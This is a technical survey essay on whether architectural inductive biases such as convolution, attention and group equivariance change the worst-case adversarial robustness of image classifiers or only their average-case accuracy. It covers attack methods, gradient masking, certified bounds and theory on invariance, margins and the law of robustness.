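# Do architectural inductive biases change worst-case robustness or only average-case behavior?

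## Worst-case and average-case performance, and what an architecture builds in

A neural network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers, which its designers fix before training adjusts the numerical weights. This arrangement makes some functions easy for the network to learn and others impossible. An inductive bias is a preference for some functions over others that exists before the network processes any data. Training methods introduce biases too, but the term here covers only those from the architecture. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small pattern detector everywhere in an image, which builds in the assumption that an edge means the same thing wherever it appears. When the assumption fits the data, the network usually needs fewer examples to reach a given accuracy.

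Accuracy on ordinary inputs does not guarantee accuracy on inputs chosen to cause errors. In the early 2010s, researchers found that deliberately chosen changes, too small for a person to notice, could make accurate image classifiers fail. They called the altered inputs adversarial examples. An architecture that raises accuracy on ordinary inputs may or may not raise it on adversarial examples, so the two must be measured separately.

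### Two scores for one model

Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss, a number that grows as a model with weights θ does worse on an input x whose true label is y. Average-case performance is the expected loss over inputs that come at random from some distribution:

E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

The distribution used to measure average-case performance can differ from the training data. Photographs from a different camera, or with random blur, still count as average-case inputs as long as nobody chose the change to hurt this particular model.

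For worst-case robustness, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a maximum inside the expectation:

E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of changes δ that the adversary may make. The expectation is on the outside, so "worst case" means the worst permitted version of each image, averaged over images the adversary does not choose.

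A full threat model states both S and what the adversary knows. A white-box adversary has the architecture and all the weights, while a black-box adversary can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Most work on images uses one of two choices of S. The max norm (ℓ∞) lets every pixel change by at most ε, and the Euclidean norm (ℓ2) limits the total length of the change. Papers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried.

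The choice of function family can greatly affect worst-case robustness without changing the average-case score. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows this with a toy task. Each image contains one vertical or one horizontal line, and every pixel is brighter by a tiny constant a in the vertical images and darker by a in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier that adds up all the pixels makes no errors, because both kinds of line add the same amount to the sum and only the constant separates the classes. Yet each image is only √d·a from the decision boundary, where d is the number of pixels. On a 28-by-28 image with a = 0.001, a change with a Euclidean length of 0.028 flips the answer, while the line itself has a Euclidean length of about 5.3. No other error-free linear classifier is more robust on this task. A quadratic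 classifier, which can represent the direction of the line, also makes no errors, and on four-pixel images fooling it takes a plainly visible change. However, the example is tiny and both classifiers were chosen by hand, so it doesn't show whether training would find the robust function in the richer family.

### Why a random change does so little

The gap between the scores has a geometric source. For example, a linear classifier on 28-by-28 greyscale images, the format of the MNIST handwritten digits, has one weight for each of the 784 pixels, and the sign of w·x + b decides the class. Adding δ to the image changes this value by w·δ. If δ has a fixed length ε, the change is largest when δ points along w, where it equals ε‖w‖.

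Now let δ = εu, where u is a random unit vector. The shift ε(w·u) averages zero, so we measure its typical size by its root mean square. The squares of u's 784 coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/784, and the cross terms in (w·u)² average zero. The mean square of w·u is therefore ‖w‖²/784, and the typical shift is ε‖w‖/28. A perturbation in the worst direction produces a shift about 28 times as large as a random one of the same length.

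Limiting the change to each pixel separately gives a similar result. The best attack moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If the weights are of similar size, moving every pixel by ε with random signs again has about 28 times less effect. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that small per-pixel changes add up in this way and tested this on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could move by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

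Although deep networks are nonlinear, their decision boundaries are often nearly flat near a given image, and where they are, the same arithmetic holds. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version in which the adversary may search only within a random subspace of m dimensions out of d. The smallest successful change is then about √(d/m) times as long as it would be without the restriction. When m = 1, the noise is purely random and the factor is √d, up to constants that vary with the draw. An adversary with 1% of the dimensions needs a change ten times the minimum, which may still be invisible. In tests on four convolutional networks, the average measured factor was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one, for subspaces down to a hundredth of the full dimension.

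By the theorem, where boundaries are nearly flat, the distances to the boundary under random noise and under adversarial perturbation rise and fall together. But the noise in an ordinary test is far too weak to reach the boundary for most images, so two architectures can both pass easily even if one has several times the worst-case margin of the other.

### What each architecture assumes

A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often three pixels by three, across the image. At each position it multiplies the nine pixels underneath by the filter's nine weights and adds the results. This design builds in two assumptions, locality and weight sharing. Locality means each output depends only on a small neighbourhood, although stacking layers widens it. Weight sharing means the layer uses the same nine weights at every position. A layer with neither assumption that connected each of 784 pixels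 to each of 784 outputs would need 614,656 weights.

A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its attention layers then replace each patch's list with a weighted average of lists computed from all the patches. The layer computes the weights from the patches' contents. It matches a "query" from one patch against a "key" from another, and the better they match, the more the second patch contributes to the first. Opposite corners of the image can therefore influence each other in the first layer, and distance doesn't affect the weights unless the network also receives each patch's position as input. Attention uses the same learned parameters to compute queries and keys for every patch, so a ViT still has some spatial assumptions, though weaker ones than a convolutional network's. An adversary who alters one patch can in principle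 disturb all the others at once, but a trained network may give that patch almost no weight.

Group convolution extends weight sharing from positions to other transformations. A three-by-three image with its top row lit can illustrate the terms orbit, invariant and equivariant, which describe what this achieves. Quarter turns light the right column, then the bottom row, then the left column, and these four images form the orbit of the original under quarter turns. The number of lit pixels is invariant because transforming the image leaves it unchanged at three. A map that marks the location of the lit line is equivariant because it turns with the image. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) writes equivariance as f(g·x) = ρ(g)f(x), where g transforms the input and ρ(g) is the matching transformation of the output. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g)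 does nothing.

Ordinary convolution is equivariant to shifts, except at image borders and in layers that lower the resolution. A group-equivariant network (G-CNN) built for quarter turns applies each filter in all four orientations, producing four response maps. Turning the image by a quarter turn rotates each map and reorders the four in a fixed way. If the network ends by averaging over positions and orientations, its output is invariant.

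If a classifier is invariant to quarter turns, an adversary who can only make quarter turns can't change its output. Brightening a single pixel, however, usually produces an image outside the original's orbit (the image and its three rotated copies), and invariance doesn't require the classifier to give that image the same label. Invariance does make the four images in an orbit equally easy to fool, because if δ fools the classifier on x, then the rotated δ fools it on the rotated x, but all four could be very safe or very fragile.

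### How attacks search for the worst input

For a deep network nobody can compute the maximum over S directly, so attacks approximate it. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The gradient ∇ₓL gives how fast the loss changes with each pixel. This single step is the exact worst case for a linear classifier under the max norm, but only an approximation for a nonlinear one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps from a random starting point inside S. After each step it projects the image back into S, which under the max norm means clipping every pixel to its permitted range.

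The same methods can make a model more robust. Adversarial training chooses the weights that minimise the worst-case loss. At each training step, PGD perturbs the current batch of images, and the model learns from the perturbed versions. Training on random noise is not a substitute, as expected from the geometry. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked one kind of MNIST network with FGSM, its error rate was 89.4%. Training the same kind of network on randomly perturbed images gave an error rate of 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise, while training it on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

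Mądry and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples generated with PGD and reached robust accuracy of over 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They found that networks need considerably more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify clean images. This complicates comparisons between architectures, because designs with different assumptions often differ in size as well.

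Results under PGD depend on how the experimenter sets up the attack, which *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still lists among the field's evaluation problems. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to remove the need for these setup choices with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. For all but one of 49 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The CIFAR-10 model from Mądry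 and colleagues lost only three points and ended at 44.04%. AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for this kind of robustness, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Many of the large drops came from gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to the adversarial inputs that exist. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's test kept 89.48% accuracy against one version of PGD and 0% against the other. The scale of a network's class scores can cause masking. When a network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, computer arithmetic rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant has this effect without changing which class the network predicts.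 Architectures can easily differ in the scale of their scores, so a PGD comparison between them may partly measure that difference.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They also listed warning signs of masking, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, or accuracy staying above zero when the adversary may change the image without limit. The second sign also appears in networks that were not designed as defences. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), an ordinary convolutional network kept 16% accuracy against an iterative attack with no effective limit on the change. A network can also have masked gradients without showing any of the listed signs, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues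 (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular model under test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of all thirteen defences they studied, most of which had already been tested with attacks that the defences' inventors called adaptive. One defence changed the architecture by replacing the usual activation function with "k-Winners-Take-All", which keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which values are kept, so the gradient at any point is informative only very close to that point. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged gradients over 20,000 random perturbations of the image, which reduced the network's accuracy from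 a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. The network had undergone adversarial training, which works well without k-Winners-Take-All, so the new activation function had made the network less robust.

Adaptive attacks are still necessary even when a defence has been tested with AutoAttack. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, studied a CIFAR-10 defence with a changed output layer. Each real class has a dummy twin, and an answer of "dummy cat" counts as "cat". Standard attacks push the image away from the true class and into its twin, so the answer still counts as correct. The defence's accuracy was 58.61% under AutoAttack and 29.52% under an attack that pushed the image away from both the true class and its twin.

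### What each kind of evidence can prove

A successful attack gives an upper bound on robustness, but a failed attack doesn't rule out a better one. A certificate proves that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's output, so it gives a lower bound. The true value lies between the two. For example, Croce and Hein tested an MNIST model with a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 93.96%, which left the robustness of 0.64% of the test images (64 out of 10,000) undetermined.

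Such tight bounds are rare, and most comparisons between architectures give only the upper bound, which comes from an attack. Suppose one network keeps 50% accuracy under an attack and another keeps 30%. Their true worst-case accuracies are at most 50% and 30%, so the second network could still be more robust. The comparison is persuasive only when someone has tried hard to break each network separately.

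The most hopeful of the three answers under test is that built-in structure lowers vulnerability outright. Wang and colleagues argue for this, reporting that convolutional networks with added rotation- and scale-equivariant layers resisted FGSM and PGD attacks better than plain ones, with no adversarial training. Gradient masking defeats these attacks, so the result needs stronger tests before it counts as good evidence. Their theoretical bound does not certify robustness either, because it relies on an estimate of the network's steepest gradient.

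An architecture might instead make a network more robust under one threat model and less robust under another. Training can do this. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, found that several methods for stopping attackers from reconstructing a face-recognition model's training images also made the model easier to fool with adversarial examples, in close proportion to the privacy gained. Detecting a similar tradeoff in an architecture requires measuring its robust accuracy under more than one threat model.

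The remaining possibility is that structure does not affect worst-case robustness. If so, an apparent advantage should disappear under a better attack, or the same failure should reappear in a network with different assumptions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) observed the second outcome in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* when they replaced a Go program's convolutional network with a vision transformer and trained opponents still beat it.

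## What theory says about symmetry, margins and attack norms

For a linear classifier, the worst case has an exact formula, so computing it doesn't depend on finding a strong attack. The distance from an image to the decision boundary is the length of the smallest Euclidean change that flips the classifier's answer. Theorists have used linear models, and a few nonlinear models that behave similarly, to work out how a built-in symmetry affects this distance.

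### A shift-invariant linear classifier can use only the mean

In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) studied linear classifiers that give the same label to an image and all its circularly shifted copies, in which pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. An image with d pixels has up to d shifted copies. The paper proved that a linear classifier that labels them all the same can separate two classes only by mean brightness.

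For the proof, let the weight vector w have length 1. Suppose every shifted copy of image x₁ scores below some threshold T, and every shifted copy of x₂ scores above it.

1. Average all d copies of an image x. Each pixel value visits each position once, so the result is a flat image in which every pixel equals the mean brightness m(x). The average score of the copies is therefore m(x)·Σwᵢ.
2. The average of numbers below T is also below T, and likewise above. So m(x₁)·Σwᵢ < T < m(x₂)·Σwᵢ, which is impossible if the two means are equal.
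3. The gap between the two sets of scores can't exceed the gap between their averages, (m(x₂) − m(x₁))·Σwᵢ. For a vector of length 1, |Σwᵢ| is at most √d, and it reaches √d when all the weights are equal. With equal weights, shifting an image doesn't change its score, so this classifier achieves the whole gap.

The largest possible margin is therefore √d times the difference between the means. If a class contains many images, the closest pair of means across the two classes determines the margin. This kind of classifier cannot separate two classes with the same mean brightness, however different they look.

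Singla and colleagues applied this to a task with only two training images. One has a white dot (value 1) on a grey background (value 0), and the other has a black dot (value −1) in the same place. The images are 2 apart, so without the symmetry requirement the best boundary is at distance 1 from each. With the requirement, only the mean pixel values matter. For images with d pixels, these are 1/d and −1/d, which gives a margin of √d · 2/d = 2/√d and a distance to the boundary of 1/√d. For a 28-by-28 image (784 pixels), the distance falls from 1 to 1/28, or about 0.036.

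Subtracting slightly more than 1/784 from every pixel of the white-dot image makes its total brightness negative, so the classifier labels it "black dot" although the white dot is still plainly visible. Without the symmetry, the best linear classifier puts all its weight on the dot's pixel, and the adversary has to erase the dot. The difference is even greater under the max norm, where the symmetry reduces the necessary change per pixel from 1 to 1/784.

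The invariant classifier does better in the average case. If the white dot appears anywhere else, the classifier without the symmetry gives it a score of exactly zero and can't tell it from a black one, while the invariant classifier is correct at all 784 positions. Random noise also does the invariant classifier little harm until its length reaches around 1, about 28 times the worst-case distance. Tests that used only shifted and noisy dots would therefore favor the invariant classifier, even though it is less robust in the worst case.

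### Infinitely wide networks on the same dots

A nonlinear network could in principle separate the dots by something other than mean brightness, but Singla and colleagues proved that training does not produce such a solution in one idealised setting. Their proof uses the fact that training a network by gradient descent on squared error becomes equivalent to kernel regression as its layers become infinitely wide. A kernel k(z, x) measures the similarity between two images, and here it depends on the architecture and the random starting weights. The trained network's output for a new image z is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images.

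Call the white-dot image x, so that the black-dot image is −x, and label them +1 and −1. By symmetry the two similarities get equal and opposite weights, and the answer depends only on the sign of k(z, x) − k(z, −x). For a fully connected network with two layers, no bias terms and the common ReLU activation (which replaces negative values with zero), the kernel is

k(z, x) = (1/π) · [ 2(z·x)(π − φ) + ‖z‖‖x‖ sin φ ]

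where φ is the angle between z and x. Replacing x with −x changes the sign of z·x, turns φ into π − φ and leaves the sine term as it was. The difference between the two similarities simplifies to 2(z·x). The decision boundary is therefore flat and perpendicular to x, at a distance of 1 from each dot image.

The convolutional version ends with global average pooling, which averages each filter's responses over all positions and makes the network shift-invariant. Its kernel averages the similarity between every patch of z and every patch of x. Each pair of patches contributes twice their product to the difference, and all pixels occur equally often in the patches, so the total is proportional to (Σzᵢ)(Σxᵢ). This boundary is also flat, but it lies where the pixel values of z sum to zero, 1/√d from each image.

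The theorem applies only to a two-layer network without biases, trained on two images that are exact negatives of each other. Singla and colleagues trained finite networks on the dots, and these behaved much as the theorem predicts despite not meeting its assumptions. They also report that more shift-invariant networks were less robust in experiments with real photographs.

### Invariance allows robustness that training misses

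A classifier can be shift-invariant without being this fragile. One example is a rule that gives an image the colour of the closest dot image, chosen from white and black dots at all 784 positions. Shifting the image moves the closest dot but does not change its colour, so the rule is shift-invariant. A white dot and a black dot are 2 apart at the same position. At different positions they differ by 1 at two pixels, which puts them √2 apart, so the two classes are never closer than √2.

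Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that if classes are at least 2r apart, a rule of this kind resists every change shorter than r. After such a change, the image is less than r from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from the other. For the dots, r is half of √2, or about 0.71. This is nearly 20 times the trained network's 1/28, and it does not shrink as images get larger. Under this rule, invariance reduces r only from 1 to 0.71.

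The linear classifier does so much worse because a flat boundary with all the white dots on one side must also have their average on that side, and the same holds for the black dots. The average of the 784 white dots is a uniform image barely lighter than grey, and the average of the black dots is barely darker. The boundary must therefore pass between two averages that are only 2/28 apart, although the dots themselves are far from each other.

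A small convolutional network can also withstand changes much larger than 1/28. With one-pixel filters and bias terms, it can ignore any pixel within 0.5 of grey and average what remains over all positions. Uniformly darkening the image by 1/784 then has no effect, and the smallest successful attack dims the dot to half its brightness, a change of length 0.5. So the fragility comes from which shift-invariant function training selects, since the architecture (at least with biases) can represent far more robust ones.

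It is less clear how far this carries over to photographs. Yang and colleagues measured distances between classes in four image datasets under the max norm. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while attacks usually allow changes of up to 0.031. However, they didn't compare shifted copies of the images, which could lie closer together. The rule also needs a complete list of the images in each class, and no such list exists for photographs of cats, as it does for the dot images. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) shows that the ordinary version, which copies the label of the single nearest training image, is inherently non-robust when the sample is finite and the labels are noisy.

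### When a symmetry improves the margin

Chen and Zhu (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied linear versions of G-CNNs and of a wider class called steerable networks, trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They compared the invariant network with a linear fully connected network trained on the same images. Across all points in the orbits of those images, the smallest distance to the decision boundary is never lower for the invariant network.

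The argument again uses averaging. Suppose the fully connected network's weight vector, scaled to length 1, classifies every orbit point correctly with a distance of at least M. Applying every transformation in the group to this vector and averaging the results gives an invariant vector. Its score on any image is the average of the original scores over the image's orbit, so that score is also at least M. The average of vectors of length 1 has length at most 1, so after rescaling to length 1 the distance is still at least M. Chen and Zhu also proved that gradient flow on the invariant network converges to the invariant classifier with the largest margin, whose margin must be at least as large as the averaged vector's.

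Both results hold for the dots. The fully connected classifier has a distance of 1 at the two training images and 0 at dots in other positions, while the invariant classifier has a distance of 1/28 at every position. On the training images alone, the fully connected network's margin is always at least as large as the invariant network's, because gradient flow gives it the largest margin of any linear classifier. The invariant network's margin is always at least as large when all the orbit points are included. This second comparison is the relevant one if the dot can appear anywhere, since the fully connected network fails on dots in new positions even without an adversary.

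Chen and Zhu also assume a less drastic kind of symmetry than circular shifts, which can move any pixel to any other position and so leave an invariant linear classifier only the mean to use. Under quarter turns, for example, each pixel of a 28-by-28 image can reach only four positions, so the classifier can use 196 separate sums of four pixels. The dots are then 1/2 from its boundary instead of 1/28.

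Three other assumptions matter:

- Some invariant linear classifier must separate the training data. A half turn makes a 6 look like a 9, so a network invariant to half turns could not meet this condition on those digits.
- The transformations must preserve Euclidean lengths, as rotations by quarter turns and circular shifts do.
- Training must continue to its limit, which it may approach extremely slowly.

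Under these assumptions, training the invariant network on the original images gives exactly the same classifier as training the fully connected one on all their transformed copies, so in this linear setting the symmetric layers have no effect on robustness beyond that of data augmentation.

Their bound on average-case error shows how far the two measures can diverge. Apart from a term common to both networks, the bound is 2R‖β₀‖/√n for the fully connected network, where n is the number of training images, R is the largest length of any image, and β₀ is an invariant classifier that gives every image a score of at least 1 in the right direction. For the invariant network, R is instead the largest length after each image is averaged over its orbit. If we apply the formula to images of a dot at a random position, with circular shifts as the symmetry, R falls from 1 to 1/28. This term is then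 28 times smaller for the invariant network, but its training images are also 28 times closer to the decision boundary.

Wang and colleagues recently proved that in nonlinear G-CNNs the margin and its steepness are the same at every point in an orbit. This does not resolve the question, because the same is true of the mean-brightness classifier, which is fragile.

### Convolution changes the norm a network resists

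So far, the adversary has been limited by the Euclidean length of its change to the input. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* that gradient descent makes different linear architectures robust under different norms.

If an adversary changes an image by at most ε in some norm, the score of a linear classifier with weights w can fall by at most ε‖w‖\*. The dual norm ‖w‖\* is the largest value of w·δ over all changes δ of norm 1. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual of the max norm is the sum of absolute values. Suppose w is scaled so that every training image scores at least 1 for its correct class and at least one scores exactly 1. Then no change with norm below 1/‖w‖\* can make the classifier mislabel a training image. Among classifiers scaled this way, the most robust for a given norm is therefore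 the one whose weights have the smallest dual norm.

When each image has more pixels than there are training images, many linear classifiers usually fit the data perfectly, and the training method and architecture determine which one results. Gradient descent on a fully connected linear network converges to the classifier with the smallest Euclidean norm, which is also the most robust one to image changes of limited Euclidean length. On a two-layer linear convolutional network, it converges to the classifier whose Fourier coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values. (Fourier coefficients describe an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine stripes.) Because the dual of that norm is the size of the largest Fourier coefficient, this classifier is the most robust one to an adversary who may change every frequency, but each only by a limited amount.

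A two-pixel example makes the difference concrete. A two-pixel image has two Fourier coefficients, the sum and the difference of its pixels, each divided by √2. Let them be 4 and 3 for the image in one class, and −4 and −3 for the image in the other. The fully connected network ends up with weights proportional to (4, 3) in these coordinates. The convolutional network puts all its weight on the larger coefficient. The smallest successful attacks are then:

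| Network | Limit on Euclidean length | Limit on the largest Fourier coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 5 | 3.57 |
| Convolutional | 4 | 4 |

The two networks are equally expressive, since both can represent every linear function of the image, and both classify the training data perfectly. Convolution makes the network less robust under one threat model and more robust under the other. This is the clearest formal case of an architecture shifting vulnerability between threat models without removing it.

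The result does not extend directly to modern networks. Faghri and colleagues' convolutional model uses filters as wide as the image, and its last layer has a separate weight for each position, so it isn't shift-invariant. With more than two layers, the theory guarantees only a stationary point, not the optimum. The Fourier norm is still useful for attacking deep networks. Faghri and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, including some adversarially trained against the usual norms. The models lost almost all their accuracy under attacks with a Fourier-norm limit of 20/255, which is a visually small change.

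Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, took the idea closer to practice by studying small filters. By the Fourier uncertainty principle, a filter confined to a few pixels must spread over many frequencies, including high ones, which correspond to fine detail. They hid a signal that revealed the class in the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 images and trained several kinds of linear network. Networks with three hidden layers gave these accuracies:

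- 98.47% with small shared filters
- 54.73% with small filters that did not share weights
- 41.21% with full connections
- 40.97% with shared filters as wide as the image

The network picked up the fine detail only when it had both locality and weight sharing. In nonlinear networks too, the adversarial perturbations that worked against small-filter convolution had more high-frequency content. Those that worked against vision transformers had less, but the transformers were no less susceptible to attack overall. The high-frequency bias also depends on the data. It did not appear on MNIST, where fine detail carries no useful information.

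### How steep attention can be

Recent theory on attention has mostly dealt with its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in a function's output to the change in its input. A small constant limits how much any adversary can change the output. A convolutional layer is linear and has the same finite constant for all inputs. Standard attention has no finite constant over all possible inputs, and its local bounds grow with the magnitude of the input and the number of patches, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). The queries and keys both scale with the input, so doubling the input quadruples their match scores. When the scores are large, nearly all the attention weight goes to one patch, and a tiny change in the input can switch it to another.

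Pixel values have a limited range, so a trained vision transformer has a finite Lipschitz constant on images. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a local bound showing that the size of this constant depends partly on how each layer spreads its attention. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves that a modified attention layer has a constant of at most 1 when its inputs have length 1, and *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) constructs whole transformers from layers with a similar limit. By contrast, *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that subtracting one attention map from another, which suppresses redundant signals, makes a model more fragile.

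These results don't show whether transformers or convolutional networks are more robust. An image's distance to the decision boundary depends on the gap between class scores as well as on how steeply those scores change, and a function can be very steep in regions far from any real image.

### A limit that depends on size

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on steepness that holds for a very broad range of architectures. Take a network with p parameters that fits n training examples in d dimensions. If it fits them more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least about

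√(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the noise and the data. Merely fitting n examples takes roughly n parameters. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded as the problem grows takes roughly nd.

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L. Bubeck and Sellke assume isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes any smooth function take nearly the same value almost everywhere. The chance that the function is far from its typical value at a random d-dimensional point is at most about exp(−d/L²). To match n noisy labels, it has to be far from that value at many independent points, which has probability about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters of limited size can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits the labels is therefore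 at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

The type of layer affects this calculation almost entirely through p, which counts a shared weight only once. A convolutional and a fully connected network with the same number of parameters therefore have essentially the same bound. Replacing dense layers with convolutions and changing nothing else lowers p, which raises the minimum steepness. Bubeck and Sellke's explicit formula for deep networks does not include attention, but their general theorem requires only that small changes in the weights cause limited changes in the function, so it should also cover attention on inputs of limited size.

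The law gives only a necessary condition, so a network with plenty of parameters can still be very steep. It also concerns the network's steepest point anywhere, not robust accuracy on test images. Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, a comparison they call highly speculative. They assumed an effective dimension of 15 to 150, since digits vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. The law then predicts that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped at around 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

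Later work has mostly relaxed the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a weaker bound, √(n/p), for any bounded data. Bubeck and Sellke needed weights of limited size, and they constructed three-layer networks with unlimited weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) shows that the law holds for two-layer ReLU networks with weights of any size, up to one logarithmic factor, and that these networks need about one neuron per training example to fit the data robustly. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to other kinds of data, including dependent samples, and to networks with several outputs.

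## Guarantees that follow from an architecture, and where they stop

If a classifier is exactly invariant to a group of transformations, an adversary limited to those transformations cannot change its predictions, even with full knowledge of the weights. Its accuracy under the worst transformation therefore equals its accuracy on the original images, which can be established without running an attack.

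An invariant network that mislabels an input also mislabels every transformed copy in that input's orbit. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) gives the extreme case of a network that always outputs zero, which is perfectly shift-invariant and useless. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, trained an exactly shift-invariant network on upright CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on upside-down ones. Its consistency, the share of images that keep their label under a random shift, stayed at 100%, but its accuracy fell from 93.97% to 44.79%. For more than half of the upside-down photographs, the network therefore gave every shifted copy the same wrong label.

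### Why ordinary networks lose shift symmetry

Convolution is shift-equivariant, but most convolutional networks also reduce the image's resolution by striding, which keeps pixels only at regular intervals, such as every second one. In a row of pixels with values 5, 1, 5, 1, keeping the first and third gives 5, 5, a bright patch. If the row shifts by one pixel, the same positions hold 1, 1, a dark patch. Chaman and Dokmanić cite earlier work in which a one-pixel shift changed a trained network's output with a probability of up to 30%.

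Blurring before striding is a common partial remedy. In the example, averaging neighbouring pixels gives 3, 3 in both cases. With real images the blurred versions still differ slightly, and activation functions such as ReLU amplify the difference by setting a value to zero in one version and keeping it in the other. Adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), by Chaman and Dokmanić, instead chooses the grid according to the image. A stride of two in each direction allows four grids, and APS always takes the one with the largest Euclidean norm. Shifting the image only changes which grid holds which pixels, so APS selects the same pixels every time. On CIFAR-10, a standard 18-layer network was 90.88% consistent, the strongest blur raised this to 98.19%, and APS raised it to 100%, even before training. APS also improved accuracy on unshifted images from 91.96% to 93.97%.

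Those figures are for circular shifts, but when a camera moves, pixels leave the picture and new ones enter. Most networks also surround each image with zeros so that filters can work at the border. A filter near the border then responds partly to the zeros, so its output depends on its distance from the edge, and each further layer carries the difference inward. With zero padding and ordinary shifts, Chaman and Dokmanić's APS networks were between 92.5% and 96.3% consistent, compared with 88.9% to 91.4% for the unmodified networks.

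Vision transformers lose shift equivariance at their first step. They cut the image into 16-pixel patches on a fixed grid, which amounts to a convolution with a stride of 16, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) finds two further causes: the position information added to each patch and, in some variants, attention that operates only within fixed windows. Attention over all patches preserves equivariance when the patches only change places.

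*Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2023) applied the adaptive idea to each of these parts. Its networks try every possible offset of the patch grid and use the one that maximises a shift-invariant score, then do the same for the attention windows. On ImageNet, this raised the consistency of four transformers under circular shifts from 87–90% to at least 99.98% without reducing accuracy, though the modified networks processed 10% to 20% fewer images per second. Consistency under ordinary shifts was higher to begin with and rose by less than one percentage point in all four transformers.

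### Accuracy under the worst shift

Consistency under random shifts is an average-case measure. An adversary can instead keep shifting the image until the label changes, which requires no knowledge of the network. The adversary can also shift it by a fraction of a pixel, as camera movement does, and APS gives no guarantee against such shifts.

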